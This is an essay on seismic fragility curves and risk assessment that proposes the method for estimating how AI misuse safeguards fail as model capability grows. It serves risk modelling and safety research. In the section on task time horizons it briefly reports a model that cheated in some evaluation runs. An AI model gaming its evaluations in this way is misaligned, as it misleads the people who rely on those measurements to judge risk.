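# Seismic fragility curves as a model for AI safeguard failure

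## How does a seismic risk assessment use fragility curves?

A seismic probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often earthquakes would cause an accident at an industrial plant, usually a nuclear power plant. Its central tool is the fragility curve, a graph of the probability that one part of the plant fails at each strength of ground shaking. Engineers draw these curves for the pumps, tanks, cabinets and walls that matter to safety. They then combine the curves with an estimate of how often each strength of shaking occurs at the site to estimate the yearly frequency of damage to the reactor core.

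Companies that release advanced AI models face a similar problem. Their safeguards against misuse sometimes fail, and both the chance of failure and the resulting harm may depend on how capable the model is. One could try drawing a fragility curve for each safeguard, with model capability in place of ground shaking. No published study appears to have applied the whole seismic method this way, so the idea is still a proposal. Whether it works depends on details of the method that a loose analogy would leave out.

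### Accidents as trees of events

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which many nuclear bodies call "probabilistic safety assessment", breaks an accident into events, gives each event a probability and combines the probabilities into an overall risk. *Probabilistic Safety Assessment for Seismic Events* (2020), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), distinguishes three levels of study: Level 1 estimates the frequency of core damage, Level 2 adds releases of radioactive material, and Level 3 adds the consequences for public health. Core damage is too rare to estimate its frequency by counting past cases, so PRA calculates it from more common failures, such as a pump failing to start, and from how those failures can combine to damage the core.

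An event tree traces what can happen after an initiating event, such as the loss of the outside power supply. It branches at each safety function the plant then needs, such as whether the emergency generator starts or the cooling pumps run. Each path through the tree is one accident sequence, which ends in a safe plant or a damaged core. An analyst calculates the frequency of a sequence by multiplying the yearly frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each branch along the path, given what has happened before it. In a seismic study, the tree starts with an earthquake of a given strength, which triggers the ordinary initiating events, sometimes several at once.

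A fault tree traces a failure back to its possible causes and supplies the branch probabilities for the event tree. Suppose cooling stops if two pumps both fail, or if the electrical bus that distributes power to them fails. The pumps go under an AND gate, and that gate and the bus go under an OR gate. Analysts then list the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the top failure. Here these are the pair of pumps and the bus alone. A seismic study normally reuses the fault trees from the plant's existing PRA. For each ordinary cause, such as a pump not starting, the analyst adds a second cause, in which the earthquake breaks the pump. Analysts also add tanks, cable trays and buildings, which an ordinary study can often leave out. The screening that IAEA describes reduces several thousand events to several hundred that need a seismic failure probability.

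### The hazard curve and the fragility curve

The calculation represents ground shaking by a single number, the peak ground acceleration, which is the largest acceleration the ground reaches in an earthquake, in units of gravity (g). The hazard curve $H(a)$ is the yearly frequency of earthquakes whose peak acceleration at the site exceeds $a$. It falls as $a$ rises, since every earthquake that exceeds 0.6 g also exceeds 0.3 g. If $H(0.3\,g) = 10^{-4}$, an earthquake exceeds 0.3 g at the site once in 10,000 years on average. The difference $H(0.3\,g) - H(0.6\,g)$ is the yearly frequency of earthquakes with peak accelerations between 0.3 g and 0.6 g.

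Seismologists build the hazard curve from a chain of models that describe which faults could rupture, how often each produces a given magnitude, how the shaking fades with distance, and how the local soil alters it. The data are the weak point, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Seismic Probabilistic Safety Assessment for Nuclear Facilities* (2021). Earthquake records are short, so seismologists have to extrapolate from them to the very rare events that a PRA covers.

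The fragility curve $F(a)$ is the probability that a component fails, given a peak acceleration of $a$. Engineers nearly always give it a lognormal form:

$$F(a) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(a/A_m)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $A_m$ is the median capacity, the acceleration at which the component is as likely to fail as to survive. The spread, $\beta$, is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of capacity. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. With $A_m = 0.9$ g and $\beta = 0.43$, the failure probability is 16% at 0.59 g, 50% at 0.9 g and 84% at 1.38 g. If $\beta$ were very small, the failure probability would jump from close to 0 to close to 1 around 0.9 g. With a large $\beta$, it rises gradually over a wide range of accelerations.

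Engineers use a lognormal curve partly because it makes the calculation easier. They often estimate capacity as a design value multiplied by several safety factors. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the logarithmic variances of independent factors add.

Each curve describes one failure mode of one component. A tank may slide, buckle or tear out its anchor bolts, and each of these may need its own curve. The definition of failure is also less settled than it appears in the formula. Dolšek (2023) points out in *Seismic Risk Assessment Of Safety-related SSCs* (structures, systems and components) that a fragility curve should describe loss of function. In practice, engineers use limits on structural response, often arbitrary ones from building codes, because the simulations do not model whether the equipment still works.

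### Randomness and lack of knowledge

The spread $\beta$ combines randomness, $\beta_R$, and lack of knowledge, $\beta_U$, which engineers prefer to keep separate. Randomness covers differences between earthquakes with the same peak acceleration. Lack of knowledge covers fixed facts about the plant that nobody knows exactly, such as the true strength of a bolt. More testing can reduce $\beta_U$ but not $\beta_R$.

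In *Seismic Probabilistic Risk Assessment of Nuclear Power Plants Using Detailed Structural Models*, Kasapoglu and Sezen (2024) estimated the fragility of a large water tank high in a hypothetical reactor building. They counted the variation in peak horizontal response as randomness, with a spread of 0.17, and the building's uncertain natural frequency as lack of knowledge, with a spread of 0.32. After adding the other sources of both, and using five ground motions in the analysis, they got total spreads of $\beta_R = 0.30$ for randomness and $\beta_U = 0.35$ for lack of knowledge, around a median capacity of roughly 1 g.

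Keeping the two apart produces a family of curves, one for each confidence level $Q$:

$$F_Q(a) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(a/A_m) + \beta_U\,\Phi^{-1}(Q)}{\beta_R}\right)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)$ is about 1.645. For a component with $A_m = 0.9$ g, $\beta_R = 0.25$ and $\beta_U = 0.35$, which are close to the water tank's values, the middle curve ($Q = 0.5$) gives a failure probability of 5% when the ground shakes at 0.6 g. The curve for $Q = 0.95$ gives 75%, which means an engineer would be 95% confident that the true failure probability is no higher than 75%. The gap between the two estimates comes entirely from $\beta_U$, the uncertainty that more information could in principle remove.

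Averaging over the whole family gives a single mean curve. It has the simple lognormal form again, with a composite spread

$$\beta_C = \sqrt{\beta_R^2 + \beta_U^2}$$

For this component $\beta_C = \sqrt{0.0625 + 0.1225} \approx 0.43$, and the mean failure probability at 0.6 g is 17%. That is more than three times the value on the middle curve, so "the best estimate" could refer to either value. Analysts use the mean curve when they want one number for the risk. They keep the family of curves when they want to show how uncertain that number is, or when they want the HCLPF capacity, a cautious estimate of the shaking a component can withstand.

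### One earthquake loads every component

In an ordinary PRA, redundancy greatly reduces the estimated probability of failure. If a pump fails once in a hundred demands, two independent pumps fail together once in ten thousand. This calculation doesn't hold for an earthquake, which shakes both pumps at once, because shaking strong enough to break one is probably strong enough to break the other.

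The remedy lies in the order of the calculation. The analyst fixes a level of shaking, reads each component's failure probability off its curve, combines the probabilities as the fault tree requires, and only then averages over the levels, weighting each by how often it occurs. At a fixed level the multiplication is legitimate, provided that nothing except the shaking links the failures. (Any link that remains goes by the name of residual dependence, and analysts have to treat it separately.)

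Sample figures from the IAEA show how much the order matters. They divide earthquakes into five bands of peak acceleration and give the probability that an earthquake in each band disables the plant's vital direct-current (DC) bus or its vital alternating-current (AC) bus. The last column below, which is not in the IAEA's figures, multiplies each band's yearly frequency by the two failure probabilities. The result is how often per year both buses would fail if shaking were the only link between their failures.

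| Peak acceleration (g) | Earthquakes a year | DC bus fails | AC bus fails | Both fail, times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.3 | 9.92 × 10⁻² | 0.000183 | 0.0000253 | 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.3–0.6 | 2.65 × 10⁻³ | 0.0391 | 0.0214 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.6–0.9 | 1.14 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.266 | 0.227 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.9–1.2 | 1.69 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.548 | 0.537 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.2–1.5 | 4.22 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.752 | 0.765 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

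The double failures add up to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ a year. An analyst who averages first would get a much lower figure. Over all the earthquakes in the table, the DC bus fails in about 0.16% of cases and the AC bus in about 0.10%. Multiplying those two averages together, and then by the total frequency of earthquakes, gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ a year, which is too low by a factor of about a hundred. This happens because some 97% of the earthquakes fall in the weakest band, where a double failure practically never happens, and they lower both averages. The exact factor depends on these sample numbers, which imply a seismically active site with an earthquake above 0.1 g every ten years. But averaging first gives too low a result whenever all the components become more likely to fail as the shaking grows.

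Strong shaking makes failures likely, so a second approximation used in ordinary PRA becomes inaccurate. When failures are rare, software can estimate the probability that at least one of two components fails by adding their failure probabilities. The error is negligible when each probability is 0.001, but at 0.6 each the sum is 1.2, which is impossible for a probability. The correct answer for independent failures is 0.84. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency warns that this shortcut overestimates seismic risk unless analysts also account for the probability of success on each branch.

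Analysts can divide the shaking into bands by intensity, typically 7 to 20 according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, so that standard PRA software can treat each band as another initiating event. They can instead work with the continuous curves.

### From two curves to a failure rate

With continuous curves the sum over bands becomes an integral. The yearly failure rate of a component, $\lambda$, is

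$$\lambda = \int_0^\infty F(a)\left(-\frac{dH}{da}\right)da$$

The hazard curve slopes downwards, so the minus sign makes $-\frac{dH}{da}\,da$ positive. This term is the yearly frequency of earthquakes with accelerations in a thin band around $a$, and multiplying it by $F(a)$ gives the yearly frequency of those that break the component. The integral for the whole plant replaces $F(a)$ with the probability of core damage at each acceleration, which comes from the trees.

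In general a computer has to evaluate this. There is a closed form, though, if the hazard curve is a power law, $H(a) = k\,a^{-K}$, where $k$ is a constant that sets the overall level and $K$ is the slope of the curve on logarithmic axes. With $K = 2$, doubling the acceleration cuts the frequency to a quarter. Integrating by parts moves the derivative from $H$ to $F$:

$$\lambda = \int_0^\infty H(a)\,\frac{dF}{da}\,da$$

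The derivative of $F$ is the probability density of the component's capacity, so $\lambda$ is the average of $H$ over all the capacities that the component might have. This makes sense without any calculus. A component known to break at exactly 0.7 g breaks $H(0.7\,g)$ times a year (if somebody keeps repairing it), and when the capacity is uncertain one takes the average. For a lognormal capacity $A$, the average of $A^{-K}$ is $A_m^{-K}\exp(K^2\beta^2/2)$, and hence

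$$\lambda = H(A_m)\,\exp\left(\frac{K^2\beta^2}{2}\right)$$

The earlier component, with $A_m = 0.9$ g and $\beta_C = 0.43$, could be at a site where $H(0.3\,g) = 10^{-4}$ a year and $K = 2$. Its median capacity is three times 0.3 g, so shaking beyond that capacity is one-ninth as frequent as shaking beyond 0.3 g: $H(0.9\,g) = 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ a year. The exponential factor is $\exp(4 \times 0.185 / 2) = \exp(0.37) \approx 1.45$. Multiplying the two gives a failure rate of about $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ a year, or one failure in roughly 62,000 years.

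The factor of 1.45 comes from the spread. It exceeds one because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones. Being weaker than expected therefore raises the component's failure rate by more than being stronger to the same degree would lower it. With randomness alone ($\beta = 0.25$) the rate would be $1.26 \times 10^{-5}$, so lack of knowledge adds 28% to the mean estimate even though it changes nothing about the component. The effect grows quickly with the slope. At $K = 3$ the same spread multiplies the rate at the median by 2.3.

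About 46% of the failures come from shaking below the median capacity of 0.9 g, where the component is more likely to survive than not. Another 24% come from shaking above 1.5 g, which happens only four times in a million years under the assumed power law. That 24% may be too high, because the power law has no upper limit and ground motion probably does. Dolšek argues that the integral should stop at a physical upper bound on ground motion, which researchers have tried to estimate for about half a century and still cannot determine precisely. If shaking above 1.5 g were impossible at this site, and the rest of the curve stayed the same, the failure rate would drop from $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ to $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$.

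### From Oyster Creek to current guidance

Kasapoglu and Sezen credit Kennedy and colleagues (1980) with pioneering the fragility approach in a study of the Oyster Creek nuclear plant in the United States. The study relied heavily on engineering judgement. The analysts took the plant's design calculations, estimated how conservative each step had been, and multiplied the resulting safety factors to get a median capacity. Procedures derived from this one are still in common use.

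In 1997, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a framework for developing the hazard curve by combining the judgements of many experts while recording their disagreements. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency calls this framework the accepted state of the art and adds that a full study of this kind can take many years. In the agency's first opinion on seismic PRA, issued in 2002, its working group judged the method mature enough for routine use. The agency wrote in its 2021 revision that later experience had confirmed this, and the IAEA also treated the general approach as well established in its detailed 2020 guide.

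Seismic risk assessment is a mature method, but specialists disagree about how to treat its uncertainty. Dolšek finds that the simplified procedures for fragility have changed little in forty years and that their accuracy is unknown. He recommends that engineers show the risk is below a target instead of trying to calculate its exact value. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency accepts that the uncertainties are large, but argues in effect that any seismic evaluation has them and that PRA at least makes them explicit. It also describes a benefit that hardly depends on the final number: engineers who walk through a plant to collect data for fragility curves repeatedly find badly anchored cabinets, pumps and tanks, which the operator can usually fix without great expense. Based on these sources, the ranking of weak points seems more reliable than the yearly frequency.

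### Capability in the place of shaking

Describing the proposed transfer to AI requires only three terms. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A misuse safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from getting harmful help from a model, such as the model's own refusals, classifiers that screen requests and answers, or checks on who holds an account. A harm step is one action an attacker must complete between gaining access to the model and causing harm, such as getting into a company's network.

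| Seismic assessment | Proposed counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Peak ground acceleration, $a$ | Capability measure, such as a benchmark score or the length of task that a model can complete |
| Hazard curve, $H(a)$ | Capability distribution: the probabilities or shares of attempts at each capability level |
| Component | Misuse safeguard, or harm step |
| Component failure | The safeguard lets harmful help through, or the attacker completes the step |
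| Fragility curve, $F(a)$ | Probability of that event at each capability level |
| Median capacity, $A_m$ | Capability level at which the probability is one half |
| Spread, $\beta$ | How gradually the probability rises with capability |
| Event and fault trees | Routes from model access to harm |
| Core damage frequency | Frequency or probability of harm |

Every curve in a seismic risk assessment describes something breaking, whereas the curves in the AI case describe both safeguards breaking and attackers succeeding at harm steps. The same mathematics applies to both as long as both probabilities rise with capability, which is an empirical question.

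The broader idea of applying PRA to AI predates the current models. In 2017, Barrett and Baum used fault trees to map routes to a catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence, without quantifying them. The fullest recent proposal is *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025). Assessors using its framework start from a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, trace paths from these to harm in society, and rate the likelihood and severity of each path in bands roughly an order of magnitude wide.

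Wisakanto and colleagues also give two reasons for not adopting the fault trees unchanged. Engineers can divide a power grid into transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can divide a neural network that way. An AI system may also find new ways to fail that no analyst included in the tree, so they compare it to a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while running. The first problem is milder for the correspondence in the table, because most of its components, though not trained refusals, sit outside the network, where testers can attack them one at a time. The second problem applies in full, and human attackers make it worse because, unlike earthquakes, they search for weak points.

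They prefer bands, but a curve with a median and a spread given to two decimals is a much stronger claim than "between one in a thousand and one in a hundred". Seismic practice partly addresses this with $\beta_U$, which can be set as large as the ignorance requires, though someone still has to choose its value.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, want to combine scenarios and numbers in one model. One of their examples is an event tree that begins with the release of a model able to devise convincing phishing schemes. It then branches on whether someone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether critical infrastructure is compromised. The tree has no probabilities on its branches. They also report a formula from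 Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability of misuse given that it exists, and the probability of harm given misuse. The formula treats a capability as either present or absent, whereas a fragility curve would let the probabilities of misuse and harm vary with the level of capability.

Touzet and colleagues complain that developers mostly stop at measuring capability. A capability score is only an input to a risk model, which must also connect the score to events in the world. The closest example in their survey to a point on a fragility curve is a 2025 study in which Murray showed cybersecurity experts the hardest benchmark tasks a language model could solve and asked how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete one step of an attack.

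## Which measure of AI capability could stand in for ground acceleration?

Earthquake engineers call the quantity on the horizontal axis of a fragility curve an intensity measure, and they have compared many candidates. Luco and Cornell (2007), in *Structure-specific scalar intensity measures for near-source and ordinary earthquake ground motions*, judged several by two criteria, efficiency and sufficiency, and considered both necessary for an accurate assessment. A measure is efficient if a building responds similarly to all earthquakes with the same value. It is sufficient if, once engineers know the value, other facts about the earthquake, such as magnitude or distance from the site, don't help them predict the response. For a measure to be usable in practice, seismologists must also be able to calculate a hazard curve for it.

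The same criteria apply to measures of AI capability. A measure is efficient if attempts to misuse models with the same score have similar outcomes, and sufficient if nothing else about the model helps predict the outcome once the score is known. Analysts also need to be able to estimate the distribution of capability on that measure.

### Why peak ground acceleration often does poorly

Peak ground acceleration is easy to read off a recording. Iooss and Le Gratiet (2017), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis of functional risk curves based on Gaussian processes*, describe it as a common choice in civil engineering, but they add that other features of the shaking also affect the load. Peak acceleration measures the shaking at a single instant. A building's response also depends on how long the strong shaking lasts, and it is greatest when the period of the shaking is close to the building's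 natural period.

Spectral acceleration accounts for the frequency of the shaking. It is the largest acceleration that a ground motion would cause in a simple oscillator with a chosen period and damping. If engineers choose the building's own period, it measures how strongly the earthquake would shake something that sways at the same rate as the building.

Mai, Konakli and Sudret (2017), in *Seismic fragility curves for structures using non-parametric representations*, compared peak ground acceleration with spectral acceleration by running 20,000 artificial earthquakes through a computer model of a three-storey steel frame. For each earthquake they recorded the drift, the largest sideways displacement between neighbouring storeys as a share of storey height. On logarithmic scales, peak ground acceleration explained 66% of the variance in drift. Spectral acceleration explained 98% in shaking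 below 0.45 g and 79% above. The spread $\beta$ of the fragility curve was between 0.56 and 0.70 with peak ground acceleration and between 0.31 and 0.37 with spectral acceleration, depending on how much drift counted as failure.

A short derivation shows where the spread comes from. Suppose the drift $D$ depends on the intensity measure $a$ as

$$\ln D = c + b\ln a + \zeta Z$$

where $b$ is the slope, $\zeta$ is the size of the scatter around the line and $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The frame fails when $D$ exceeds some limit. Solving for the probability of this gives a lognormal fragility curve with $\beta = \zeta/b$. A curve can therefore be wide because outcomes scatter a lot, or because they hardly respond to the measure at all. A wide curve is also expensive to estimate. The number of simulations needed to pin down the median to a given precision grows with the square of the spread,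 so going from 0.31 to 0.56 roughly triples it. (Mai and colleagues warn that curves from this regression can be far off, because the real scatter isn't constant. Fitting the observed failures directly worked better.)

The usual test of sufficiency starts from the same regression. Analysts regress the leftover scatter on the earthquake's magnitude or distance, and if either has a statistically significant effect, the measure is insufficient. A pass is weak evidence when data are scarce, since a small sample can easily miss a real effect. *Comparative assessment of alternative methods for evaluating the optimality of ground motion* (Dahal, Burton and Handcock, 2023) describes this test and compares ten measures on ten wood-framed buildings, where peak ground acceleration was among the most sufficient. Its sufficiency depends on the structure, so engineers have to repeat the test for each kind.

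### A general index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model with capability $C$ has an expected score on benchmark $b$ of

$$s_b = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\alpha_b(C - D_b))}$$

where $D_b$ is the difficulty of the benchmark and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores one half. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, so the fit can place two models on one scale even if nobody has run them on the same test.

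The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary. Epoch fixed them by setting one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130 and another, GPT-5, at 150, which doesn't make GPT-5 15% more capable. The ratio $a/A_m$ in the seismic formula therefore has no meaning here, and the curve has to use a difference instead:

$$F(C) = \Phi\left(\frac{C - C_m}{\beta}\right)$$

with $C_m$ as the index value at which failure is as likely as not, and $\beta$ in index points. Little is lost by this, since the seismic formula also works with a difference once it has taken logarithms.

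The index has no maximum score, because Epoch can keep adding harder benchmarks. But benchmarks that the leading models have nearly maxed out do little to distinguish them, so these models' index scores depend on the few benchmarks that remain difficult. The index probably predicts harm best where an attacker needs broad competence, and worst where success depends on one specialised skill, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. Much like peak ground acceleration, it is widely available but ignores the particular "structure" under load. Its coverage of many models makes a capability distribution comparatively easy to construct.

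### The length of task a model can complete

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, expresses capability in hours. Its 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a falling S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

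A model's failure rate plotted against task length is a fragility curve, with task length as the load and the model as the component. The model's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, is the median capacity. The horizon leaves out the spread, which can matter a great deal to an attacker. Suppose two models both have a horizon of four hours, but one succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks and the other at 70%. An attacker who needs ten one-hour steps in a row, with no retries and independent failures, succeeds 35% of the time with the first model and 3% with the second.

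Hours have a natural zero, so the lognormal formula applies unchanged. But if a model completes most of even the longest tasks, the curve never falls to 50% within the data, and the time horizon has to be extrapolated. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

METR's June 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how uncertain a time horizon can be. The model cheated in some runs, and its horizon is 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours depending on how METR scores the cheating. Counting a cheating run as a failure must give a shorter horizon than counting it as a success. For a harm step with an invented median of 40 hours and spread of 0.8, the attacker's chance of completing the step would be 6%, 76%, or over 99%. Any plausible refinement of the fragility curve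 would change the estimate far less than the choice of scoring does.

It isn't obvious which scoring an analyst of misuse should prefer. A faked result would be no use to an attacker, but getting the answer by breaking out of the test's restrictions might be evidence of the very skill a network intrusion needs.

The time horizon looks most promising for harms that take long, unsupervised work at a computer. It should be less useful for predicting harms that involve getting a few good answers on a laboratory problem or writing persuasive messages with a model, because neither task depends much on how long the model can keep working.

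### A benchmark for each step

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use domain-specific measures in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They divide an attack into steps and, for each quantity they have to estimate, use the benchmark with the most tasks resembling that step, such as Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. This is like replacing peak ground acceleration with spectral acceleration at a building's own period, because the measure now depends on what is under load. They concede that the match is usually imperfect, since an ideal benchmark would test every skill the step needs.

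They set three main requirements for a benchmark. The best models must still score well below the maximum, researchers must accept it as a meaningful test, and its tasks must correspond to what happens in the risk scenario. The last requirement is efficiency, which domain experts assess by judgement, whereas an earthquake engineer would run a regression.

The first two requirements conflict over time. Murray and colleagues judge a benchmark's acceptance by signs such as citation counts and inclusion on influential leaderboards, which take time to accumulate while models keep improving. Once a benchmark saturates, curves drawn against it can no longer distinguish between the most capable models. Ground acceleration doesn't have this problem, because 2 g is as easy to express as 0.2 g. When saturation happens, analysts have to ask their experts again using a new benchmark or convert the old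 scores. Epoch's method could help with the conversion because it places benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale, though the result would depend on the assumption that they all measure the same ability.

Uplift studies, which compare how people perform a task with and without AI help, provide richer evidence than tests of the model alone and come much closer to what a harm curve requires. Murray and colleagues nonetheless use benchmarks, because uplift studies are expensive, each apply to only one model and soon go out of date. This choice makes sense given the practical requirement above, since nobody can estimate a distribution over a measure that exists for only a handful of models.

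### When one number has to become two

To simplify their questions to experts, Murray and colleagues also require that tasks can be ranked by difficulty, and assume that a model which solves a hard task can solve all the easier ones. The hardest task a model solves is then enough to describe its ability on the benchmark. Real models are less consistent, and one may solve a difficult cryptography puzzle but fail at an easier web exploit, while another does the reverse. The differences between domains can be larger still, so two models with the same score on a general index may differ greatly in how much they help a hacker or someone working with pathogens.

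Earthquakes have uneven profiles too, and engineers found a fairly easy way to deal with them. Baker and Cornell (2005), in *A vector-valued ground motion intensity measure consisting of spectral acceleration and epsilon*, scaled 40 recordings of real earthquakes to the same spectral acceleration and ran them through a model of a seven-storey concrete frame. They repeated this at 13 levels of shaking. The frame's response still varied at each level, and a second number, epsilon, explained some of the variation.

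Epsilon is how many standard deviations the original recording's spectral acceleration was above the value expected from an earthquake of that magnitude at that distance. Raising epsilon from 0 to 1.5 changed the predicted response by a median of 34% over the 13 levels. Changing the magnitude by half a unit changed it by 16%.

Epsilon helps predict a building's response because an unusually high value at one period is often a local peak, with ordinary shaking at other periods. When engineers scale two recordings to the same value at the building's main period, the one with the peak is weaker at other periods. Those periods also affect the response because the building sways in faster patterns too, and its main period lengthens as damage sets in. Ignoring epsilon led to overestimates of the response.

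A benchmark score can also be a local peak. A model trained heavily on tasks like those in a hacking benchmark will score higher than its general ability would suggest, and probably higher than its performance in the rest of a real attack would justify. A counterpart to epsilon would be the domain score minus the score predicted from the general index, divided by the typical size of such differences. If two models had equal hacking scores, we would expect less from the one with the larger positive value. Whether this holds for harm steps needs to be tested, and so far the only support for the idea is the seismic precedent.

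A second measure isn't always worth having. If it has a correlation of $\rho$ with the scatter that the first one leaves, the spread shrinks from $\beta$ to $\beta\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the spread by only 13%, and it takes 0.8 to reduce it by 40%. The price is a hazard calculation with two dimensions:

$$\lambda = \sum_i \sum_j F(x_i, y_j)\,P(y_j \mid x_i)\,\nu(x_i)$$

Here $\nu(x_i)$ is the yearly frequency of shaking in band $i$ of the first measure, $P(y_j \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the second measure then falls in band $j$, and $F(x_i, y_j)$ is the failure probability for the pair. Standard hazard software already produced $P(y_j \mid x_i)$ for epsilon, but an AI analyst would have to estimate it from scratch. Experts would also have more to judge, because Murray and colleagues aim for about five capability levels for each quantity, and two measures with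 five levels each make 25 combinations.

Giving each step's curve its own measure, say a hacking score for the intrusion and a persuasion score for the phishing message, doesn't avoid the problem. The analyst would then have to fix two levels of capability, whereas the seismic calculation fixes one level of shaking. Models that hack well tend to write well too, so averaging over the two scores separately would repeat the mistake that made the double bus failure look a hundred times too rare. Engineers also have to treat measures jointly when they predict several kinds of damage in one building. Kohrangi, Bazzurro and Vamvatsikos (2016), in *Vector and scalar IMs in structural response estimation*, found that such predictions benefit from several correlated measures, and that analysts then need the joint hazard of all of them.

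A second measure is needed when models with the same value on the first still differ enough on the second to change the estimated risk. This is harder to test for AI than for buildings. Baker and Cornell could scale a recording to the spectral acceleration they wanted, and they note that the effect of epsilon would otherwise have been harder to see, because the two quantities are correlated. Analysts can't raise a model's hacking ability by 30% while holding its other abilities fixed, so they have to compare existing models, most of whose scores have risen together. The best comparison is probably between models from different developers with about the same index value, but there won't be many of them at any one level.

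### Whose capability counts?

Even a good measure gives wrong answers if the two halves of the calculation use different definitions of it, as happened with spectral acceleration. The ground shakes in two horizontal directions. Seismologists typically averaged the two when they calculated hazard curves, while structural engineers often used only one when they analysed a frame. Both called the result "spectral acceleration". Baker and Cornell showed in *Which Spectral Acceleration Are You Using?* that mixing the two definitions understates the risk, because averaging removes some of the variation that produces extreme shaking. Earlier papers, including some of their own, had made this error. At one hypothetical site, the level of shaking with a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years was 12% higher for a single direction than for the average.

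For AI, the corresponding mismatch is between the model as tested and the model in an attacker's hands. An evaluator runs it with certain tools, prompts and limits on computing power. An attacker may add better tools or, if the developer has published the model's weights, train it further on hacking. But a skilled evaluation team may get more out of the model than an amateur with an ordinary account. Murray and colleagues give the example of asking experts about a criminal group with full access to the model. This specifies the attacker, but the benchmark score that places a real model on the axis still comes from the evaluator's setup.

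One of Baker and Cornell's remedies is to leave both halves as they are and widen the spread to cover the difference. This can be adapted to AI. Suppose the logarithm of the attacker's capability equals that of the tested capability $t$, plus an average shift $\delta$ and random variation with standard deviation $\sigma$. The curve in terms of tested capability is then

$$F(t) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(t/A_m) + \delta}{\sqrt{\beta^2 + \sigma^2}}\right)$$

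Suppose a harm step has a median of eight hours on METR's scale and a spread of 0.5, and evaluators measure a model's horizon at four hours. With no correction, the attacker succeeds 8% of the time. If attackers' setups vary with $\sigma = 0.5$ but are no better on average than the evaluator's, this rises to 16%. If their tools also double the horizon on average ($\delta = \ln 2$), it rises to 50%. These inputs are illustrative, but a doubling doesn't seem extreme.

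In the seismic case the two definitions had the same median, so widening the spread was enough. With AI the shift in the median is likely to matter more than the extra spread, and it would need a separate estimate for each type of attacker, since the shifts for a state agency and a lone amateur may have opposite signs. Evaluators could estimate the shift by testing the same model in their standard setup and in the best setup each type of attacker could plausibly assemble. They would have to repeat the tests after release, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model whose weights haven't changed.

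## What replaces the hazard curve when capability rises and stays?

An earthquake shakes a plant for about a minute, but a capable AI model stays available for months or years, or permanently if its developer has published the weights. The hazard curve gives a number of events per year, and it isn't obvious what to count as an event when the load arrives once and remains.

The seismic frequency depends on assumptions about time. In the usual approach, which Iervolino (2017) describes, the main earthquakes at a site follow a Poisson process, meaning that they occur independently at a constant average rate. If damage doesn't accumulate from one earthquake to the next, structural failures follow a Poisson process too, and the failure rate $\lambda$ is enough to give the probability of at least one failure in $T$ years:

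$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda T}$$

*A Generalized Framework for Performance-Based Earthquake Engineering* (Nardin, Marelli and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions behind this: one damaging event doesn't change the chance of another, the hazard stays constant, the structure has no memory, and it returns to its undamaged state immediately after each event. The arrival of a new capability level doesn't fit these conditions because it happens only once. Attempts at misuse are a better counterpart to earthquakes, since they recur.

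### Three distributions over capability

An analyst might start with the uncertainty about how capable one model really is. In January, METR (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the developer Anthropic, at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. If $g(c)$ is the probability density the analyst assigns to the model's true capability $c$, the probability that an attempt succeeds is

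$$P = \int_0^\infty F(c)\,g(c)\,dc$$

Suppose a harm step has an invented median of 16 hours and a spread of 0.8. An attacker using Opus 4.5 would complete it 8.5% of the time if the true horizon is 320 minutes. The figure is 1.5% at the bottom of the interval and 37% at the top. Averaging over a lognormal distribution with about the same width gives 11%. This is a probability per attempt, not per year. The width of $g$ reflects lack of knowledge, like an engineer's uncertainty about the strength of a bolt.

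A forecast of the best available capability at a future date $t$ has a similar formula, with a density that depends on the date:

$$P(t) = \int_0^\infty F(c)\,g_t(c)\,dc$$

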